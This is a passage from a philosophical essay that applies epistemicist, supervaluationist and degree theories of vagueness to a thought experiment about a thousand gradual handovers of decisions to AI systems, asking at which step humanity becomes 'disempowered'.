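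Epistemicists can reply that their opponents have the same problem. Supervaluationists say that usage leaves open a range of cut-offs. According to Domosławski (2022), in *Shifty Semantics and Slippery Slopes*, epistemicists answer that usage would then have to fix the edges of the range, which is no easier to explain. For example, it is as mysterious how people's habits could select both step 401 and step 701 as how they could select step 523. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the range has exact edges, but it is less effective against someone who says that the edges are vague too.

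Williamson also has a rule for cases that usage does not seem to settle. If nothing makes a statement true, it is false. So if the way people use "bald" is not enough to make the word apply to a man, it does not apply to him. Teller objects that this begs the question, because it assumes that a word must either apply or not apply in every case.

The rule also gives conflicting cut-offs for the thousand steps. Suppose usage does not settle whether people are disempowered at steps 401 to 700. "People are disempowered" is then false at all of those steps, and the cut-off is step 701. But by the same rule, "people have meaningful influence" is also false at those steps, so people lose their influence at step 401. Since being disempowered just means lacking meaningful influence, these cut-offs cannot both be right. An epistemicist could say that one of the two expressions is basic and that the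 rule applies only to it, but would need a reason for choosing that one. In *Williamson on Epistemicism*, Dorr (2005) raises the general worry by asking whether there are symmetrical cases that a default of falsehood cannot resolve.

People sometimes leave a matter open on purpose, which epistemicists have trouble accounting for. Williamson imagines a new word, "dommal", whose inventors say only that it applies to all dogs and to nothing that is not a mammal. He concludes that cats are not dommals. Wright compares this to a hiring committee that decides to interview Jones, decides not to interview anyone without a doctorate, and then adjourns. It would be strange to infer that the committee has already rejected Dr Smith. Similarly, a parliament might declare that the country governs itself as long as human institutions can overturn every decision an AI system makes, and does not govern itself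 once they can overturn none. Williamson's reasoning implies that the parliament has already settled every intermediate case, though most people would say it has left them for later.

Facts about the world can sometimes settle what a word refers to, even when speakers don't know those facts. People used the word "water" for H₂O long before they knew any chemistry, because that was the substance around them. If institutions had a tipping point of the kind in Sahoo's model, "disempowered" might refer to what lies beyond it, although nobody had planned that. Wright replies that "water" works this way because speakers intend it to stand for whatever the stuff turns out to be, whereas someone who says "stand roughly here" has no such intention about where "here" ends. "Disempowered" may be closer to "water" than to "roughly here", since people who worry about disempowerment think there is something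 to find out about it. But in that case research could find the cut-off. If the loss is gradual throughout, there is no special boundary for the word to refer to.

Nobody has yet explained how usage could select one step out of a thousand. Williamson (1996), in *What makes it a heap?*, attributes much of the resistance to his view to the idea that all truths are accessible to us. That may be right, but Wright is asking what makes step 523 the cut-off as well as how anyone could tell. An epistemicist has to rest the case on logic and accept that the missing explanation may or may not be found.

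### Why nobody can know where it is

If there is a cut-off, epistemicists need to explain why people cannot discover it. Williamson starts from the fact that a word's meaning depends on how a whole population uses it, in more conversations than anyone could follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to long-range weather, in which a butterfly flapping its wings in Tokyo could set off a tornado in Kansas. If a few journalists had written about automation in slightly different terms last year, the cut-off for "disempowered" might have been step 522 instead of 523, and nobody would have noticed. *Epistemicism and modality* (Yli-Vakkuri 2016) describes our judgements as insensitive to the small differences in usage that change what our sentences mean.

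The rest of the explanation is that knowledge requires more than being right by luck. Wright describes a row of garden canes, each a sixteenth of an inch longer than the one before. Knowing a cane's length by eye requires a margin for error. A person can know at a glance that a cane is less than six feet long if it is well under six feet. If it is only just under, the same glance would have produced the same belief about a cane slightly over six feet, so even a true belief is a lucky guess.

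Williamson applies this to meaning. Suppose step 522 is the last safe step, and somebody believes that people are not disempowered at step 522. The belief is true. But the cut-off could easily have been one step earlier, and that person would then have used the same sentence with the same confidence and been wrong. So they do not know that step 522 is safe. The general principle is:

if people know that step n is safe, then step n+1 is safe.

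The last step people know to be safe therefore comes before the last safe step, 522. They cannot know that step 522 is safe, because if they did, step 523 would be safe too. Similarly, they cannot know that they are disempowered at step 523, because if they did, they would already be disempowered at step 522.

This principle resembles the main premise of the sorites argument but does not lead to the paradox. The sorites premise goes from "step n is safe" to "step n+1 is safe", so it can be applied repeatedly. Williamson's principle goes from "people know that step n is safe" to "step n+1 is safe". Applying it again would require people to know that step n+1 is safe, which the principle does not establish. Williamson thinks this also explains why the sorites premise is so tempting. When a manager knows that people still have meaningful influence, it is true that one more handover will not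 take it away.

The manager may not be able to tell whether they have that knowledge. Suppose step 400 is the last step that people can know to be safe. The margin for error implies that step 401 is safe too. Now suppose people could also know that they know step 400 to be safe. If they accepted the margin for error and reasoned correctly, they could work out, and so know, that step 401 is safe. That contradicts the assumption that step 400 is the last step they can know to be safe. So they cannot know that they know step 400 is safe, even though they do know it is safe.

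Epistemicists explain higher-order vagueness by saying that the borderline region has unclear edges because people cannot tell exactly where their own knowledge ends. A government that resolved to stop at the last step it knew to be safe would therefore have trouble doing so, since it could not identify that step either.

The margin also has to be large. If the cut-off is step 523 and slight changes in usage could move it by only one step, people should be unsure only about steps 522 and 523. For every step from 401 to 700 to be uncertain, slight changes must be able to move the cut-off down by 122 steps or up by 178. That is possible, since the weather is at least as sensitive to slight changes, but epistemicists have assumed this sensitivity without measuring it.

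Wright doubts that the margin for error explains enough. Someone who cannot tell by eye which cane is the last one under six feet can use a tape measure, so the margin explains why looking fails but not why every other method would fail too. An epistemicist can answer that a tape measure helps only because people know exactly what "less than six feet long" means. Nobody knows exactly how little influence "disempowered" stands for, so nobody knows what to measure. Wright anticipates this answer and says that this further ignorance would then need explaining. The dependence of meaning on countless small facts about usage partly explains it, but suggests only that the cut-off is extremely hard to find, not that people cannot find it.

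Even philosophers who grant that the cut-offs exist have criticized Williamson's explanation of why we cannot know them. Magidor and Kearns (2008), in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, assume for most of their paper that vague expressions have exact cut-offs, but argue that Williamson has not explained our ignorance of them. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, argues that margins for error do not govern all inexact knowledge, because we can have inexact knowledge of a quantity that could not easily have been different. By that reasoning, if the meaning of "disempowered" were very stable, people might still be unable to locate its cut-off, and Williamson's explanation would not apply. Yli-Vakkuri, who is sympathetic to epistemicism, wrote in 2016 that several recent challenges of this kind had gone unanswered.

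### What perfect data would leave unknown

If people had a complete list of who decides what and who can overrule whom, they would know which step the world had reached, but not whether they were disempowered at that step. Epistemicists have to explain ignorance of the step differently from ignorance of whether people are disempowered at it.

Dorr explains why an ordinary margin for error, one that concerns the facts, could account only for ignorance about the step. If a hundred grains, suitably arranged, can make a heap, then that could not have been otherwise, so there is no nearby situation in which the belief that they can is false. The possible error has to lie in the words. The sentence "a hundred grains can make a heap" could easily have meant something slightly different and false. Similarly, even if nothing in a full description of the world at step 540 could easily have been otherwise,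 the word "disempowered" could easily have had a slightly different meaning.

If epistemicists are right, people could be disempowered and unable to know it even with perfect data. Investigators might uncover a hidden lock-in, like the one in Greaves's dictatorship, by finding that engineers can no longer switch off the system that runs the power grid, or that a supposedly reversible contract has no exit clause. These are facts about what people can still do, and investigators can discover them. They could not discover that the cut-off was step 523, because no file or measurement records it.

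Epistemicists disagree, as Beall points out, about whether any mind could know where a vague word's cut-off lies. Williamson sets out to explain why a particular kind of thinker, such as human beings, cannot know. On his account, a being that could follow every use of a word, and work out how its meaning depended on those uses, might be able to locate the cut-off. A sufficiently capable AI system might then know which handover had disempowered humanity, and people who wanted to find out would have to trust its answer.

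Sorensen holds that no thinker could know the answer in a true borderline case, because some truths have nothing that makes them true. The *Review of "Vagueness and Contradiction"* describes his example of a card with the same sentence on both sides, stating that the sentence on the other side is false. If the two sentences have truth values, one is true and the other is false. But the sides are alike, so whatever made one sentence true would make the other true as well. Sorensen concludes that one of them is true and nothing makes it so. If the cut-off at step 523 were a truth of this kind, nothing would select that step, so Wright's question about what selects it would have no answer and there would be nothing to investigate. Some will feel that this gives up on the question. Jago (2013), in *The Problem with Truthmaker-Gap Epistemicism*, also argues that the view is incompatible with higher-order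 vagueness, which most philosophers want to keep.

### The chance of having passed the cut-off

If the cut-off has a definite location that people do not know, they can treat it like other unknown facts and spread their confidence over the possibilities. The simplest way is to treat every step from 401 to 700 as equally likely to be the cut-off, which gives each a 1 in 300 chance. At step n in the borderline region, the chance that people are already disempowered is then (n − 400)/300.

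Epistemicism does not require every step to have the same chance of being the cut-off. The cut-off might be more likely to be near the middle of the region, where people's judgements are most divided. The last column of the table gives the figures if the chance rises steadily from step 401 to the middle and then falls at the same rate.

| Step | Chance that people are already disempowered, if all cut-offs are equally likely | The same chance, if middle cut-offs are likelier |
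|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0% | 0% |
| 475 | 25% | 13% |
| 550 | 50% | 50% |
| 625 | 75% | 87% |
| 700 | 100% | 100% |

The margin for error gives some support to the last column. If people can know that step 400 is safe, step 401 must be safe too, so giving each step in the range an equal chance of being the last safe one puts slightly too much weight on the edges.

A 1 in 300 chance is small enough for anyone approving a single handover to ignore, but on the epistemicist account, ignoring it is where the sorites argument goes wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that rounding each small probability down to zero leads to inconsistency. Someone who is certain of each step from 401 to 700, taken on its own, that it is not the cut-off should be willing to give away 300 tickets, one for each step, that each pay $300 if that step is the cut-off. But at a 1 in 300 chance, each ticket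 is worth a dollar, and anyone who collected all of them would be entitled to $300 without being able to say which ticket had won.

People get no signal when they pass the cut-off for "disempowered", unlike a person who steps on a mine. If someone crosses 150 of 300 squares that contain a single mine and nothing explodes, the mine must be in the remaining 150, so the chance that the next square holds it has risen from 1 in 300 to 1 in 150. At step 550, people have taken the first 150 of the 300 borderline steps, but they have no evidence that the cut-off is still ahead. The chance that the next handover is the decisive one is therefore still 1 in 300, and the chance that it has already happened is 50%.

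The philosopher Stephen Schiffer thinks ordinary probability doesn't apply to borderline cases. His example is Donald, who is borderline old and borderline bald. Under the standard rules, adding a second uncertain claim usually lowers the probability, but Schiffer thinks we should be just as confident that Donald is old and bald as that he is old. If he is right, nobody can simply add up the chances of 300 cut-offs. His proposal has trouble, though, with claims that mix vagueness with ordinary uncertainty. Adding "and has an even number of hairs" ought to lower our confidence, and it is hard to say how the two kinds of confidence should combine. An epistemicist avoids this difficulty by treating both as ordinary uncertainty.

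### Whether such a cut-off is worth fearing

If people at step 550 accept a 50% chance that they are already disempowered, it is not obvious that they should fear this. Hartry Field denies that a rational man can fear that he has just passed the threshold of being old, and Nicholas Smith holds that we cannot even guess that the threshold for baldness is the 400th hair. People need very little evidence to fear or guess something. If they cannot fear that they have passed a threshold or guess where it is, the most likely reason may be that anyone who understands a word like "old" or "bald" knows it has no threshold.

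Epistemicists can reply by returning to the tickets. A person may feel no fear about any one step, but someone who bets against all 300 is bound to lose once, so they must give each step some small chance of being the cut-off, whether they feel it or not. This shows that a consistent bettor who accepts that there is a cut-off cannot rule out every step, but not that the cut-off is worth worrying about.

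People at step 550 who somehow learned that the cut-off was step 523 would learn nothing about their courts, wages or elections, since they already have a complete list of who controls what. A patient who fears what a disease will do to them, by contrast, learns something about that from a test result. The cut-off also depends on how people use the word "disempowered". If they had used it slightly differently, the cut-off might have been step 560, and people at step 550 would not have counted as disempowered, even with the same powers they have now.

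An epistemicist can fairly answer that this is true of every word. If people had used "poison" to mean bread, arsenic would still kill them. Usage determines which condition a word refers to, but not how bad that condition is. People who fear disempowerment fear having too little influence over their lives, whatever that condition is called.

The comparison with poison is of limited help because arsenic and bread have very different effects, while the condition that begins at step 523 is almost the same as the one that begins at step 522. If a few people had chosen their words differently, everyone would have been talking about the earlier one instead. To fear step 523 in particular, a person would need a reason to think it matters morally which side of the line the world is on, and neither classical logic nor the margin for error provides one. Without such a reason, the 50% at step 550 measures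 uncertainty about which word fits the situation, not the chance of some further harm that the complete list of decisions left out.

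## Supervaluationism: a range of steps with no settled answer

Perhaps nobody can find the cut-off for "disempowered" because people never set one. Supervaluationists think people have only partly decided what a vague word means and could complete its meaning in many equally acceptable ways. On their view, a sentence is true if it comes out true on every acceptable completion, and false if it comes out false on every one. "People are disempowered at step 550" comes out true on some completions and false on others, so they count it as neither true nor false.

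Fine (1975) gave the theory its classic statement in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, and Keefe (2000) defended it at length in *Theories of Vagueness*. Weatherson (2003) writes in *Review of “Theories of Vagueness”* that supervaluationism appeals largely because its rivals all seem to require either mysterious sharp boundaries or radical changes to logic.

### Completing the meaning of a word

*The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness* (Wright 2010) gives an example of what an incomplete meaning would be like. Suppose the word "pearl" has only two rules. Anything with a certain chemical composition and appearance that formed naturally in an oyster is a pearl, and nothing without that composition and appearance is a pearl. An artificial pearl has the right composition and appearance but did not form in an oyster, so neither rule decides whether it is a pearl. Examining it more closely would not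 help. Wright does not think ordinary vague words work like this, but supervaluationists do. They can also say, against Williamson, that the inventors of "dommal" left cats undecided.

A sharpening is one acceptable way of making a vague word exact. It must keep the word's clear cases, so no sharpening of "bald" can exclude Yul Brynner. It must also respect the connections between words. Fine describes a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. When both words are made exact, the blob can be pink or red but not both, because moving one word's boundary moves the other's. "The blob is pink and red" is therefore false, although "the blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are each neither true nor false.

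If the blob is also borderline small, "the blob is pink and small" is neither true nor false, since some sharpenings make the blob both pink and small and others don't. The two sentences about the blob differ in status even though their parts have the same status, so Fine concludes that the status of an "and" sentence isn't determined by the status of its parts alone. He used this argument against both degree theories and theories with a single middle value between true and false.

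### The thousand steps

A full sharpening of "disempowered" would have to specify how much each kind of decision matters. To apply this to the series of handovers, we can simplify each sharpening to a cut-off, the first step at which people count as disempowered. The cut-offs run from step 401 to step 701, which makes 301 sharpenings. Step 700 is borderline, so people must count as safe at that step on at least one sharpening, which requires the cut-off at step 701.

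| Sentence | Sharpenings on which it is true | Status |
|---|---|---|
| People are disempowered at step 300 | 0 | False |
| People are disempowered at step 550 | 150 | Neither |
| People are disempowered at step 800 | 301 | True |
| People are either disempowered at step 550 or not | 301 | True |
| If people are disempowered at step 500, they are disempowered at step 501 | 301 | True |
| If people are safe at step 500, they are safe at step 501 | 300 | Neither |
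| One more handover never disempowers people | 0 | False |
| Step 523 is the first at which people are disempowered | 1 | Neither |
| Some step is the first at which people are disempowered | 301 | True |

The most surprising result, in the last two rows, is that "some step is the first at which people are disempowered" is true, although no sentence naming a particular step is. The general claim is true on every sharpening because each has a first disempowering step. But that step is different on each sharpening, so any step somebody names comes first on at most one of them.

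This also explains what is wrong with the sorites argument. Its main premise, that one more handover never disempowers people, is false on every sharpening, even though no single instance of it is false. For example, "If people are safe at step 500, they are safe at step 501" fails only on the sharpening that puts the cut-off at step 501. A manager who approves one more piece of automation because it will not make the difference relies on a claim that is true on at least 300 of the 301 sharpenings, but when a thousand managers reason this way, their claims taken together are false.

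Supervaluationists can also accept Sorensen's claim that if two countries hand over the same decisions but one starts a day earlier, that country becomes disempowered first. The claim is true wherever the cut-off goes, provided it is the same for both countries. Supervaluationists need not conclude, as Sorensen does, that one particular day is decisive.

### Asking at step 550 whether it has begun

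If somebody asks at step 550 whether people have become disempowered, neither "yes" nor "no" is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it as an advantage of the theory that this neatly explains why nobody can know the answer. Epistemicists have to explain how a fact could stay hidden from everyone. On the supervaluationist account there is no hidden fact, so an AI system that had followed every use of the word "disempowered" could answer no better than anyone else.

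People at step 550 could still truthfully say that they were not disempowered at step 400, that they will be by step 701 if the handovers continue, and that if they were disempowered at step 500, they still are. A historian could truthfully write that disempowerment began somewhere between steps 401 and 701, without leaving out a more exact date.

The same treatment gives a range of dates for an existential catastrophe. In the earlier example of a steady fall in expected value from 2027, the date was 2041 or 2072, depending on whether the loss had to exceed 50% or 90%. If every fraction between those two is an acceptable sharpening, "an existential catastrophe has occurred since 2027" is false until 2041, neither true nor false between 2041 and 2072, and true from 2072.

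The figure of 150 sharpenings out of 301 is close to the epistemicist's 50% chance that people are already disempowered, but it means something different. The 50% measures confidence about a single correct cut-off, whereas a supervaluationist thinks that none of the 301 sharpenings is more correct than the others. If being true means being true on every sharpening, the chance that "people are disempowered" is true at step 550 is zero, and so is the chance that it is false. This theory of truth leaves open how to choose when a matter is indeterminate.

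### A true "some step" with no true instance

Supervaluationists accept that some step is the first at which people are disempowered, the same claim that makes epistemicism hard to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions the "ontological honesty" of this. A supervaluationist who asserts the claim will add, when pressed, that there is not really a sharp threshold, so one may wonder how much the assertion meant.

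Fine replies that the sentence is true because of a step, though which step it is differs from one sharpening to another. He compares it to an ambiguous sentence. Suppose John has gone to the river bank and not to the bank that keeps his money. "John went to the bank" is then true on one meaning and false on the other, but "Either John went to the bank or he didn't" is true on both, even though neither half is. Keefe similarly distinguishes the truth of a "some" sentence from the truth of any instance of it, and uses theories of conversation to explain why people are reluctant to assert the sentence without asserting an instance.

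Similarly, a hiring committee can decide to appoint one of two finalists but adjourn before deciding which one. The committee will meet again, though, whereas speakers of English may never go back to finish defining "disempowered".

The philosopher Michael Tye objects that logicians give an ambiguous sentence a single meaning before they ask whether it is true. If a sentence would be true however people completed its meaning, perhaps it becomes true only once they do. Fine thinks vagueness resembles ambiguity in its logic but not in how people understand it. He likens an ambiguous sentence to several pictures printed on top of one another, and a vague one to "an unfinished picture, with marginal notes for completion". We can call an unfinished picture realistic if it would be realistic however it was finished.

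Fine's position seems reasonable for sentences like "people will be disempowered by step 701". Such a sentence is safe to rely on however its meaning is completed, and a sentence in exact language could offer no more. "Some step is the first" is also safe to rely on, but it guarantees only that any acceptable line must fall somewhere. People who hear it usually take it to mean that a line is already there.

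Wright has pressed a related objection elsewhere, which García-Carpintero discusses. "No one can knowledgeably identify a precise boundary between those who are tall and those who are not" seems plainly true. But any sharpening gives "tall" an exact boundary, such as 180 centimetres, which people can easily identify. The sentence is then false on every sharpening, so the theory seems to make a plain truth false. García-Carpintero replies that "tall" occurs here in a description of what somebody can identify, and that such descriptions arguably concern the word as people actually understand it, before anyone sharpens it. This seems right, but it means that supervaluationists cannot apply their test mechanically to sentences about what people know or believe, such as "Nobody knows which handover disempowered humanity".

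### Reasoning with "definitely"

Supervaluationists add the word "definitely" to the language to describe borderline cases. "People are definitely disempowered" is true if "people are disempowered" is true on every sharpening, and false otherwise. At step 550, people are neither definitely disempowered nor definitely not disempowered. Every argument that is valid in classical logic stays valid in the language without "definitely", but several familiar rules of inference fail once the word is added.

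Whenever "people are disempowered" is true, it is true on every sharpening, so "people are definitely disempowered" is true as well. The second sentence therefore follows from the first. Three standard rules then give bad results at step 550:

- By conditional proof, if B follows from A, then "if A, then B" is true. This gives "if people are disempowered, they are definitely disempowered". But on 150 sharpenings people are disempowered and not definitely so, so the sentence is not true.
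- By contraposition, if B follows from A, then "not A" follows from "not B". Somebody could then argue that since people are not definitely disempowered, they are not disempowered. The premise is true at step 550 and the conclusion is not.
- By argument by cases, people are either disempowered or not, and whichever they are, they are definitely so. The borderline region would disappear.

Keefe replaces these rules with weaker ones and suggests that people accept the originals because they mistake them for the replacements. In her version of conditional proof, if B follows from A, one may conclude only "if definitely A, then B". Weatherson replies that this leaves very little of the original. The new rules are too weak to prove even "if people are disempowered, then people are disempowered", although that sentence is true on every sharpening.

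Another option is to change the definition of a valid argument. Varzi (2007), in *Supervaluationism and Its Logics*, distinguishes two definitions. On the global definition, an argument is valid if its conclusion is true on all sharpenings whenever its premises are true on all sharpenings. On the local definition, it is valid if its conclusion is true on every sharpening on which its premises are true. Varzi prefers the local definition, although the global one is far more popular. On the local definition, "people are definitely disempowered" does not follow from "people are disempowered", because on some sharpenings only "people are disempowered" is true, and the three bad results never arise. The drawback is that some arguments count as invalid although they could never lead from a true premise to an untrue conclusion. Incurvati and Schlöder, by contrast, think supervaluationists should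 welcome the failure of conditional proof, because it allows them to treat vagueness about the borderline region in the same way as vagueness about the original word.

Everyone should want to block at least the argument by contraposition, because an official who shows that people are not definitely disempowered has not shown that they still have meaningful influence. Both Varzi's definition and Keefe's rules block it, so the objection shows that supervaluationism is less tidy than its supporters claim but does not refute it.

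### The edges of the borderline region

A more serious problem is that the list of 301 sharpenings has two exact edges, just as a simple middle category would. People stop being definitely safe at step 401 and become definitely disempowered at step 701. The sorites argument also returns, because it seems obvious that if people are definitely safe, one more handover will not change that.

The philosopher Mark Sainsbury invented the word "child\*", which applies to everyone under sixteen and to nobody who is eighteen or over. Its definition does not cover people aged sixteen and seventeen, so they are borderline cases. Many philosophers nevertheless feel that "child\*" is not vague, because nobody could be in doubt about who the borderline cases are. If there were exactly 301 sharpenings of "disempowered", its borderline region would have exact edges too, and the same objection would apply.

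In *Vagueness as Indeterminacy*, Weatherson argues that "child\*" is vague and considers three reasons for denying it. The first is that the word is undefined for people of sixteen and seventeen. He accepts that a word left undefined for some cases is precise, but thinks this need not be true of every example like "child\*". The second is that its borderline region has no borderline cases of its own, but he sees no reason to define vagueness as requiring them. The third is that nobody can build a sorites argument out of "child\*". The same is true of "has few children", yet most people would call "few" vague. An academic with one child has few children and an academic with five does not, but one more child is too large a change for anyone to feel obliged to ignore.

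Weatherson may be right about how philosophers should use the word "vague", but that would not help a supervaluationist with the handovers. "Disempowered" does not seem to have edges like those of "child\*", whether or not we call words with such edges vague.

Fine answered in 1975 that "borderline" is vague too. If Herbert is a borderline case of a bald man, James, who has slightly fewer hairs, may be a borderline case of a borderline case. More than one list of sharpenings is then acceptable. The table compares a narrow list, with cut-offs from step 411 to 691, and a wide one, with cut-offs from step 391 to 711.

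| Steps | Status on the narrow list | Status on the wide list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 390 | Safe | Safe |
| 391 to 410 | Safe | Borderline |
| 411 to 690 | Borderline | Borderline |
| 691 to 710 | Disempowered | Borderline |
| 711 to 1,000 | Disempowered | Disempowered |

Step 405 is now a borderline case of a borderline case, while step 550 is borderline on both lists. But this leaves four exact edges instead of two. Fine's remedy is to allow different collections of lists, then different collections of those collections, with no natural place to stop.

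Wright argues that an exact edge returns however many levels of vagueness are added. Call people "absolutely safe" if they are definitely safe, definitely definitely safe, and so on without end. They are surely absolutely safe at step 0, where they decide everything. If people are absolutely safe, they are also absolutely absolutely safe, so the edge of "absolutely safe" cannot blur at any higher level. Either the absolutely safe steps end at an exact step, or the sorites argument applies to them. Fine had already seen that truth on every acceptable sharpening at every level would be exact. The only alternative he could find was that the collection of acceptable sharpenings is intrinsically vague.

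Keefe's answer is close to that alternative. She says that "acceptable sharpening" is vague, like "tall", so there is no precise and unique set of acceptable sharpenings to count. Weatherson objects that her own theory implies there is a unique set, because there is one on every way of making "acceptable sharpening" exact, and on her theory a sentence that is true on all sharpenings is true. He adds that a sentence's truth depends on which sharpenings are in fact acceptable, not on which ones the word "acceptable" fits, so the vagueness of that word should make no difference.

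Keefe accepts that there is a first disempowering step but denies that any particular step is the first. She could likewise accept that there is a unique set but deny that any particular set is the one. The borderline region would then have a first step only in the sense in which "disempowered" has a cut-off. This reply should satisfy people who accepted the earlier one about "some step", but it offers nothing new to those who did not. It also does not answer Weatherson's point about the word "acceptable".

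### Whether there is a regress at all

If each level of borderline case needs its own steps, a series of a thousand steps is also too short for infinitely many levels. Wright, following Delia Graff Fara, points out that some steps would have to be borderline at infinitely many levels. Bobzien's *Columnar Higher-Order Vagueness, or Vagueness is Higher-Order Vagueness* proposes a theory in which this is true of every borderline step. In this theory, anything borderline is also a borderline case of "borderline", and so on at every higher level, while anything clear is clearly clear. No step is therefore a clear borderline case, which fits the difficulty people have in agreeing on examples.

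Keefe (2015), in *Modelling higher-order vagueness*, objects that Bobzien's theory erases a distinction that people can easily make. Near step 405, an observer might wonder whether people are still clearly safe, but would not be tempted to call them clearly disempowered. Near step 695, the reverse is true. The theory gives both steps the same status. It also has the awkward result that "there are borderline cases" is itself a borderline claim.

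Wright thinks the whole hierarchy is an illusion and traces it to two mistakes, one of which concerns new words. Michael Dummett had observed that if people introduced the word "eminence" for anything between a hill and a mountain, they would still be unsure where hills end and eminences begin. Wright denies that this shows the border between hills and borderline hills was vague all along, because a new word can change what the old ones mean. A child who knows only "red" and "blue" will put reddish purple bricks in the red bin, and may take them out after learning the word "purple". Any remaining doubts would then be about three new concepts, and would not be evidence about the original two.

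The other mistake is to explain smooth change by supposing that every boundary, including the boundaries of the borderline cases, has a further group of borderline cases. A row of colour patches can run from red to orange so gradually that nobody can point to the first borderline patch, whereas a row of real pearls, then artificial pearls, then plastic ones changes abruptly. Wright's argument that such an explanation of smoothness cannot work applies equally to the handovers.

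Suppose somebody describes every step completely, and no two neighbouring steps get incompatible descriptions. The descriptions of steps 0 and 1,000 are incompatible, so there must be a closest pair of steps whose descriptions are incompatible. Say these are step 500, described as "leaning safe", and step 510, described as "leaning disempowered". The description of step 501 must be compatible with both, or there would be a closer pair. If step 501 is in fact leaning safe, its description omits that and is incomplete. If it is not, "leaning safe" stops applying after step 500, and the series has a sharp boundary there.

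So no vocabulary can completely describe a smooth change step by step, and adding levels of borderline case does not help. If the descriptions can be incomplete, exact words are enough. As a boy grows, we can describe him as exactly five feet tall, then as within an inch of five feet, then as exactly five feet one, and no two neighbouring descriptions conflict. Wright concludes that for explaining smooth change it is "about as helpful to believe in higher-order vagueness as in fairies". He thinks the smoothness comes from the limits of what people can tell apart.

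Defenders of higher-order vagueness reply that "borderline" behaves like other vague words and can be used in its own sorites argument. People rarely speak of borderline borderline cases, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy this may be only because such phrases are confusing, like saying that one knows that one knows. Wright's argument about smoothness looks sound to careful readers in either camp, since it assumes nothing controversial about borderline cases. But it does not rescue supervaluationism. Even without an endless hierarchy, a cut-off at step 401 is either acceptable or not, and supervaluationists still have to explain why that does not give the borderline region an exact edge.

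### Fine's later view

Fine himself has since abandoned supervaluationism for an account on which vagueness is a feature of a range of cases. In 2020 he challenged the assumption that a single case can be borderline in its own right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares borderline status on Fine's newer account to the bubble in a spirit level, which has to be somewhere but can move. If people had to say at each of the thousand steps whether they were disempowered, they would have to withhold judgement somewhere to avoid drawing a sharp line, but it does not follow that they would have to withhold it at any particular step.

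Fine holds that nobody can deny "people are either disempowered at step 550 or not", or the corresponding sentence about any other step. But he thinks one can deny the long sentence that joins them all with "and", because it implies a sharp cut-off. That long sentence is a theorem of classical logic, so he has to replace classical logic with a weaker one. Williamson objects that Fine's logic rejects too many reasonable inferences. For example, somebody who accepts that a patch is not both red and orange, and that it is red, cannot conclude that it is not orange.

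On Fine's later view, the lack of a settled answer is a feature of the whole series and gives no single step a special status. "There is no settled answer" is therefore the wrong reply to someone at step 550 who asks only about that step. This is plausible for steps that differ only slightly from their neighbours, but some single cases seem unsettled even without a series. The encyclopedia's example is whether cutting one head off a two-headed man would decapitate him. Similarly, if only a hundred officials could overrule AI systems, people might disagree about whether humanity had lost its influence, even if they never considered ninety-nine officials or a hundred and one.

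## Degree theories: disempowerment that is partly true

Many people would answer "partly" if asked at step 550 whether humanity has become disempowered. Degree theorists can take this answer literally because, unlike epistemicists and supervaluationists, they allow a sentence to be partly true. On their view, no single handover starts the disaster, because each one only slightly raises the degree to which "people are disempowered" is true, on a scale from 0 to 1.

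### How much, how true and how bad

"Disempowerment is a matter of degree" can mean that people may lose more or less influence, that the sentence "people are disempowered" may be more or less true, or that the loss may be more or less bad. A degree theory of vagueness concerns only the truth of the sentence. An epistemicist can agree that influence shrinks gradually and still think that "disempowered" has an exact cut-off.

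To see how loss and truth differ, suppose that every handover removes a thousandth of people's influence. Suppose also that "people are disempowered" is completely false up to step 400 and that its truth then rises evenly, reaching 1 at step 700. (This makes step 700 the first clear case instead of the last borderline one, which keeps the arithmetic simple.)

| Step | Share of influence lost | Truth of "people are disempowered" |
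|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 475 | 0.475 | 0.25 |
| 550 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| 700 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 900 | 0.9 | 1 |

People lose two-fifths of their influence before the sentence starts to become true. After step 700 they go on losing influence, but the sentence is already completely true. Similarly, a man of 200 centimetres is taller than a man of 195, but "he is tall" is completely true of both.

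The table does not measure how bad the loss is. Most of the harm could come before step 400 or after step 700, so the 0.5 at step 550 does not mean that half the harm has occurred.

### Calculating with degrees

*The logic of inexact concepts* (Goguen 1969) was among the first works to propose a logic of this kind for vague words, and *Truth, Belief, and Vagueness* (Machina 1976) defended it philosophically. Machina's example is Horatio, whose efforts in the garden are a borderline case of planting petunias. Calling "Horatio planted petunias" partly true means that he succeeded to some degree and failed to some degree, not that he failed but came close.

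Machina adopted rules that the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz had devised for another purpose. If v(A) is the degree of truth of a sentence A, then:

- v(not A) = 1 − v(A).
- v(A and B) is the smaller of v(A) and v(B).
- v(A or B) is the larger of v(A) and v(B).
- v(if A, then B) is 1 if B is at least as true as A, and otherwise 1 − (v(A) − v(B)).

When every sentence has the value 0 or 1, these rules give the same results as classical logic. Classical logicians treat "if A, then B" as equivalent to "not A, or B", but under the rules above, that equivalence would make "if people are disempowered, then people are disempowered" only half true at step 550. Machina thinks it should be completely true, since its two halves always have the same value. Under the rule he chose, "if A, then B" is less than completely true only when B is less true than A, and by the same amount.

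"People are safe" is 200/300 true at step 500 and 199/300 true at step 501, so "If step 500 is safe, so is step 501" is 299/300 true. Every such conditional between steps 400 and 700 has the same value, and all the others are completely true, so the manager's claim that one more handover won't make the difference is always true or very nearly true.

But the small shortfalls add up. If it is completely true that step 400 is safe, applying 30 of these conditionals guarantees only that the conclusion is at least 0.9 true. After 150 the guarantee falls to 0.5, and after 300 nothing is guaranteed. As Machina puts it, "the truth guarantee slowly leaks away". The comforting argument is therefore reliable over a few steps but becomes useless by 300, without failing at any single step.

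Degree theorists disagree about whether to blame the reasoning or the premises. Machina counts an argument as fully valid only if its conclusion must be at least as true as its least true premise. By that standard, even one step of the reasoning is slightly faulty, because it leads from premises true to degrees 200/300 and 299/300 to a conclusion true to degree 199/300. Others call the reasoning valid, since it never leads from completely true premises to a conclusion that is less than completely true, and say that the premises are not quite true. The disagreement makes little practical difference, because the loss of truth is the same on both accounts.

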